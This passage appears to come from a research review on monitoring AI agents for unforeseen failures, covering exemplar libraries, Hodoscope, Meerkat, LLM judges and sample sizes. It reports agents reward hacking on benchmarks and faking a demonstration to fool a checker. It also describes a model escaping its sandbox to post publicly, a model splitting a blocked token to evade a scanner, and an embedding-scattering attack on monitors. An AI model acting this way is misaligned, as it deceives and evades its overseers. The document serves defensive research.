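| Run length in words, and number of steps | It may only be recognising long or short runs |
| Number of calls to each tool | The order and content of the steps add nothing |
| DTW distance to the nearest stored failure | A more elaborate distance is unnecessary |
| Distance between averaged embeddings | Comparing runs step by step is unnecessary |
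| Distance to the nearest good run | Storing failures adds nothing |
| LLM judge with no description or examples of the removed kind | A library adds nothing to a capable reader |

Simple baselines can be strong. *AgentLens* (2026) scores coding runs by how well they follow known good solutions, and its score separated passing from failing runs with an AUROC of 0.766. A simple baseline that matched each run to its single closest good run reached 0.805.

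About 50 failures of each removed kind would be enough to detect modest generalisation. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a monitor that flags at random would catch six or more of the 50 about 4% of the time, while one with a true recall of 20% would do so about 95% of the time. A tester comparing two monitors would need about 230 failures for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in recall, if the monitors disagree on 30% of failures.

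The number of kinds of failure tested matters more than the number of failures of each kind. If recall varies between kinds with a standard deviation of 30 points, the average over 20 kinds is uncertain by about ±14 points, and doubling the failures per kind would hardly reduce that. A reasonable minimum is therefore 20 kinds with 50 failures each, or 1,000 failures, plus 1,000 good runs to measure the false-alarm rate to within about 1.4 points. With far fewer good runs, the false-alarm rate would be too uncertain. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but its true rate could still be as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs were faulty, its precision could be as low as 55%.

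ProbeAgent's collection has enough failures in total, but its largest fine-grained group has only 15. A tester could hold out broad categories one at a time, or hold out fine-grained groups and pool the results, but could not measure recall separately for each of 20 kinds of failure.

A nearest-exemplar monitor would pass if, for most of the broad kinds of failure removed from its exemplars, its recall was well above 5%, above its flag rate on matching good runs, and above the recall achieved using only length and tool counts. If it passed only when the tester removed fine-grained groups, it would be useful against unseen variants of known failures but not against unseen kinds. The tester would then need to repeat the experiment with a second agent and a second domain, since a pass with one agent may not carry over.

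## How does a failure nobody has described get into the library?

Someone has to find a first case of the failure and store it. The benefit then depends on how many later failures resemble that case. Recent tools make first cases much easier to find, but there is little evidence that a stored case helps catch other kinds of failure.

### Finding the first case early

Suppose an agent will fail in some new way $m$ times, and reviewers notice each failure with probability $q$. As soon as they notice one, they add it to the library, and the monitor then catches a share $c$ of the rest. It can catch the $j$-th failure only if reviewers noticed at least one of the $j-1$ before it, which has probability $1-(1-q)^{j-1}$. Summing over all $m$ failures gives the expected number of catches:

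$$c\left(m - \frac{1-(1-q)^m}{q}\right)$$

| Chance that reviewers notice a failure ($q$) | Share of later failures caught ($c$) | Catches out of 10 failures | Catches out of 100 failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 60% | 2.1 | 54 |
| 50% | 60% | 4.8 | 59 |
| 10% | 100% | 3.5 | 90 |

If the failure happens only ten times, better reviewing helps more than a monitor that catches every later case, but if it happens a hundred times, the monitor helps more. Most kinds of failure still missing from a large library are rare, so discovering them is probably a bigger problem than catching later cases. The Good–Turing estimate indicates how often these missing kinds will turn up, but not what they are.

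### Comparing groups of runs

Reading runs at random is slow, because most of them are fine. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a tool that instead looks for actions that are much more common in one group of runs than in others. The groups might be different models on the same benchmark, or one model on different tasks. The idea is that when one agent finds a loophole, the others often haven't found it. Hodoscope works in five steps:

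1. It splits each run into actions, which are single tool calls with their results.
2. A language model summarises what the agent did and why, leaving out the names of files and projects.
3. An embedding model turns each summary into numbers, and the tool places all the actions on a two-dimensional map, with similar ones close together.
4. For each group, the tool measures how densely its actions fill each part of the map, and subtracts the average density of the other groups.
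5. A person looks at the actions where the difference is largest and decides whether they are bad.

With $K$ groups, and $\hat{f}_g(p)$ as the density of group $g$ at point $p$, the difference in step 4 is

$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat{f}_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \neq g}\hat{f}_{g'}(p)$$

Suppose deleting tests makes up 6% of one agent's actions and none of two other agents' actions. Reading files makes up 40% of the first agent's actions, compared with 44% and 46% for the other two. If we treat these shares as densities and subtract the others' average from the first agent's share, the difference is +6 points for deletions and −5 for reads, so the map highlights the deletions even though reads are far more common. If all three agents deleted tests equally often, the difference for deletions would be zero and the map would not highlight them.

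The tool found a new loophole in Commit0, a benchmark where agents rewrite code missing from a software project. The map highlighted a cluster of actions in which the model MiniMax-M2.5 read the project's version history, which still contained the original code. The agent was copying that code. After the benchmark's maintainers closed the loophole, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12.5 points.

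All these scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests there were 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and the others lost two each. Losing two could partly be chance, but MiniMax-M2.5 also took almost four times as long after the fix, as expected if it now had to write the code itself.

Zhong and colleagues also rediscovered two known problems. Agents cheated on ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks they can pass only by cheating, and a model called iQuest copied from version history on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs. Each of the three discoveries took the researchers less than ten minutes of reviewing and at most 12 actions.

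To measure the saving, they had the tool rank the actions in the group with the problem, and counted how many a reviewer would read before reaching a bad one:

| How the reviewer chooses actions | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Hodoscope without comparing groups | 1 | 62 | 4 |
| Hodoscope without summaries | 3 | 8 | 31 |
| Least like the other groups' clusters | 4 | 20 | 87 |
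| At random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

Hodoscope cut the reading by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with random sampling. The fourth method resembles a distance-from-success monitor, except that it measures distance from other groups' runs, good or bad. It did worse than Hodoscope on all three benchmarks, although the researchers used the right answers to choose its settings. One likely reason is that many harmless actions are also unlike anything else. Hodoscope looks for behaviour that one group repeats and the others don't, so it gives less weight to a single odd action.

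The counts hold only if the reviewer recognises a bad action on sight. On two of the benchmarks, though, the bad action was looking at version history, which honest programmers do all the time. The counts also leave out the work of finding the right group, and Commit0 had 15 models to check. Hodoscope may also miss a failure that happens in a single run or is equally common in every group.

An LLM judge can miss such an action too. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of the SWE-bench actions, the judge called it "a routine investigation step" and flagged it only after they described the loophole. This was one action from one run, and the description nearly gave the answer away. A judge that also saw the agent copy the fix might not have needed the description.

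### Searching for failures spread over several runs

Some failures can't be seen in any single run. For example, someone might ask a model for a script that encrypts files, and in a separate conversation ask for a web page demanding payment to unlock them. Each request could have an innocent purpose, but the script and the page together make ransomware.

*Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, by Stein, Brown and colleagues, describes Meerkat, a system built to find sets of runs that together amount to a violation. Meerkat groups similar runs into clusters, and clusters into larger clusters. An AI agent then receives a written description of the violation, searches the clusters, compares runs that look related, and returns the sets it finds.

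One test mixed six harmful conversations about biology with harmless ones, for a total of about 600. A monitor that read one conversation at a time had an average precision near 0, while Meerkat reached 0.14 with the model Qwen3.5. A random order would score about 0.01, so Meerkat was much better than chance but still ranked many harmless conversations above harmful ones.

Meerkat's advantage was smaller for reward hacking on ImpossibleBench, where one run is usually enough to show the cheating. But on real runs of CyBench, a set of cybersecurity challenges, it found cheating in 16 of 464 successful attempts (3.4%), about four times the rate in earlier audits. Stein and colleagues confirmed these cases by hand, but nobody has labelled all the runs, so the number it missed is unknown.

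Meerkat also found the first documented case of reward hacking on BountyBench, another cybersecurity benchmark. The agent lacked the software it needed to run a vulnerable program, so it wrote a fake demonstration that satisfied the automatic checker. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Meerkat found that the developers of the top-ranked agent had given it a file containing correct answers. Replacing the affected results with those of the next-best agent using the same model lowered the top agent's score from 81.8% to 71.7% and its rank from first to fourteenth.

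Unlike Hodoscope, Meerkat needs a description of what to look for. Given a broad description of cheating, it found forms of cheating that nobody had listed, so it can supply a library with unseen variants. But a search for cheating is unlikely to return an agent that emailed a customer's file to the wrong company. Hodoscope could in principle find that failure if one group of agents made the mistake more often than the others.

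An attacker can also break up the clusters. Stein and colleagues added 250 tokens of meaningless text to each harmful conversation, chosen to scatter the conversations across the embedding space. On ten cases of cyber misuse, Meerkat's average precision fell from 0.10 to 0.01. The attack required access to the embedding model. Nearest-exemplar monitors probably have the same weakness, since they also rely on similar runs having similar embeddings.

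### Learning from people's reactions

Sometimes the first sign of a failure is an upset user. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses LLM judges to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and check whether the assistant did anything to cause it. OpenAI then clusters the problems to identify common themes. Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to include assistant behavior that broke OpenAI's rules for its models.

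In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and the assistant's code removed entire rows. The request was ambiguous, so the mistake became clear only when the user ran the code and complained. The request and the code alone would have given a monitor little basis for flagging the mistake.

This method relies on someone reacting to a failure, although it needs no list of failures. An agent that works alone for hours gets no complaints during that time, and its user may never learn that a file went to the wrong company. A library that relied on complaints would therefore mostly contain failures that people notice.

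### How much does one stored case cover?

Suppose an operator stores the run in which MiniMax-M2.5 copied code from version history on Commit0. If the distance measure ignores project names, iQuest's copying on SWE-bench would probably be close to that run, since both agents did much the same thing. Agents on CyBench have also cheated by searching the web for published solutions. Those searches serve the same purpose as the copying, but they would be far from the stored run if the distance were based on tools or commands.

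If the exemplar contains only the command that reads the history, the monitor will also flag honest agents that run it to find out why someone changed a line. The operator can avoid some of these false alarms by including the copying in the exemplar. Generated look-alikes, which Peng and colleagues used against jailbreaks, could widen the monitor's coverage, but only to forms that the generating model produces.

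### Showing stored cases to a judge

A monitor can retrieve the stored failures closest to a run and let an LLM judge decide whether they apply, instead of raising an alarm whenever a run is close to one. Retrieval can then use a loose threshold, because the judge can reject a poor match.

Two experiments show how examples affect a judge, although in both the researchers chose the examples beforehand instead of retrieving the nearest ones for each run. Zhong and colleagues picked six actions that Hodoscope had found on ImpossibleBench, such as edits to tests, and added them to the prompts of four judges with explanations of why each action was cheating.

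| Judge | AUROC without examples | AUROC with examples | Recall without examples | Recall with examples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.619 | 0.684 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.679 | 0.712 | 36% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.905 | 0.907 | 71% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.967 | 0.926 | 86% | 58% |

Recall here is measured at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The examples raised the weakest judge's AUROC by 6.5 points, but it still caught nothing at that rate. The strongest judge did much worse with the examples, even though the prompt described them as non-exhaustive and they came from the same benchmark used for the test. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have made the judge focus on particular patterns. The figures don't show whether it missed other forms of cheating or scored honest runs as more suspicious.

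Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, gave judges examples of both good and bad behaviour. Their benchmark has 3,010 responses to questions, coding tasks and reasoning problems, one good and one bad for each request. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from recall therefore gives the paired discrimination defined earlier. Each cell shows the figure without examples first, then the figure with them.

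| Judge | Recall | False-alarm rate | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% → 82% | 32% → 48% | 32 → 34 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 83% → 78% | 41% → 35% | 42 → 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% → 89% | 36% → 46% | 49 → 43 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70% → 70% | 39% → 29% | 31 → 41 |

For GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3, the examples mostly changed how readily the judge raised an alarm, not how well it told good from bad. Only Qwen3-14B clearly improved. These are older models, so the results may not hold for current judges.

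Neither experiment deliberately left a whole kind of failure out of the examples. Yang and colleagues came closer by training a judge on one kind of misbehaviour and testing it on others. After training on insecure code, Qwen3-8B caught almost all the insecure code in the test, but its recall on specification gaming in code, where a model exploits a loophole in the task, fell from 57% to 10%.

The judge's false-alarm rate on the same tasks fell from 47% to 1%, which would look like an improvement to an operator who checked only false alarms. But the gap between its detection and false-alarm rates barely changed (10 points before training and 9 after). The judge was already poor at detecting specification gaming, and training on another kind of failure made it pass nearly everything.

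Retrieval probably helps little with unseen kinds of failure, and it could mislead the judge. In the earlier example, the closest stored failure to the misdirected customer file was the deleted folder. A good judge might notice that both agents did something outside their task, but a weaker one might pass the run because nobody deleted anything. When Felicia and colleagues removed the examples of a category, the judge's timing barely worsened, which suggests that a capable judge relies more on its general knowledge than on matching cases.

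One precaution is to show the judge no stored cases when none is close to the new run, so that it judges an unfamiliar run as it would without a library. Another is to store a similar harmless run with each failure. For the version-history case, this could be a run in which an agent read the history to understand a bug and then wrote its own fix. The judge could then compare the new run with both, instead of seeing only reasons for suspicion.

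### Testing monitors on recorded incidents

Stored failures can also test a monitor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that OpenAI's existing tests had missed in a model designed to work alone for long periods. In one, the model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and posted them publicly on GitHub. In another, a scanner blocked the model from using a login token, so the model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran.

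OpenAI found these failures during limited internal use and paused access to the model. It turned the failures into tests, trained the model further, and added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it. OpenAI then put the model back into a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more than the old ones, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

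The model did not always repeat its earlier actions, so this replay tested more than whether the monitor recognised identical runs. But OpenAI had designed the safeguards with these incidents in mind. Passing shows that the monitor can catch known failures and perhaps close variants. Keeping the tests also ensures someone notices if a later change makes the monitor miss the known failures again.

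An incident can show whether a monitor catches unseen kinds of failure only if the monitor was built before the incident, as in the test that Dorn and Variengien sketched. Even then, the record contains only failures that somebody noticed. If an earlier monitor found most of them, a new monitor built in a similar way will probably do well on them and miss what the earlier one missed.

Other organisations' incidents can help add failures that the library lacks. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* appeared in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. An LLM judge can use a written report directly, but a nearest-exemplar monitor needs the run or a reconstruction of it.

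OpenAI also evaluates its layered monitors with simulated attacks, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to defeat the monitors) and audits of current internal traffic. Simulated attacks and red-teaming can include failures that have never happened, but a person or a model has to think of them first. An audit can find a kind of failure that nobody thought of if it includes runs the monitors did not flag. If that kind occurs in one run in 1,000, auditors need to read about 3,000 random runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, and they still have to recognise it.
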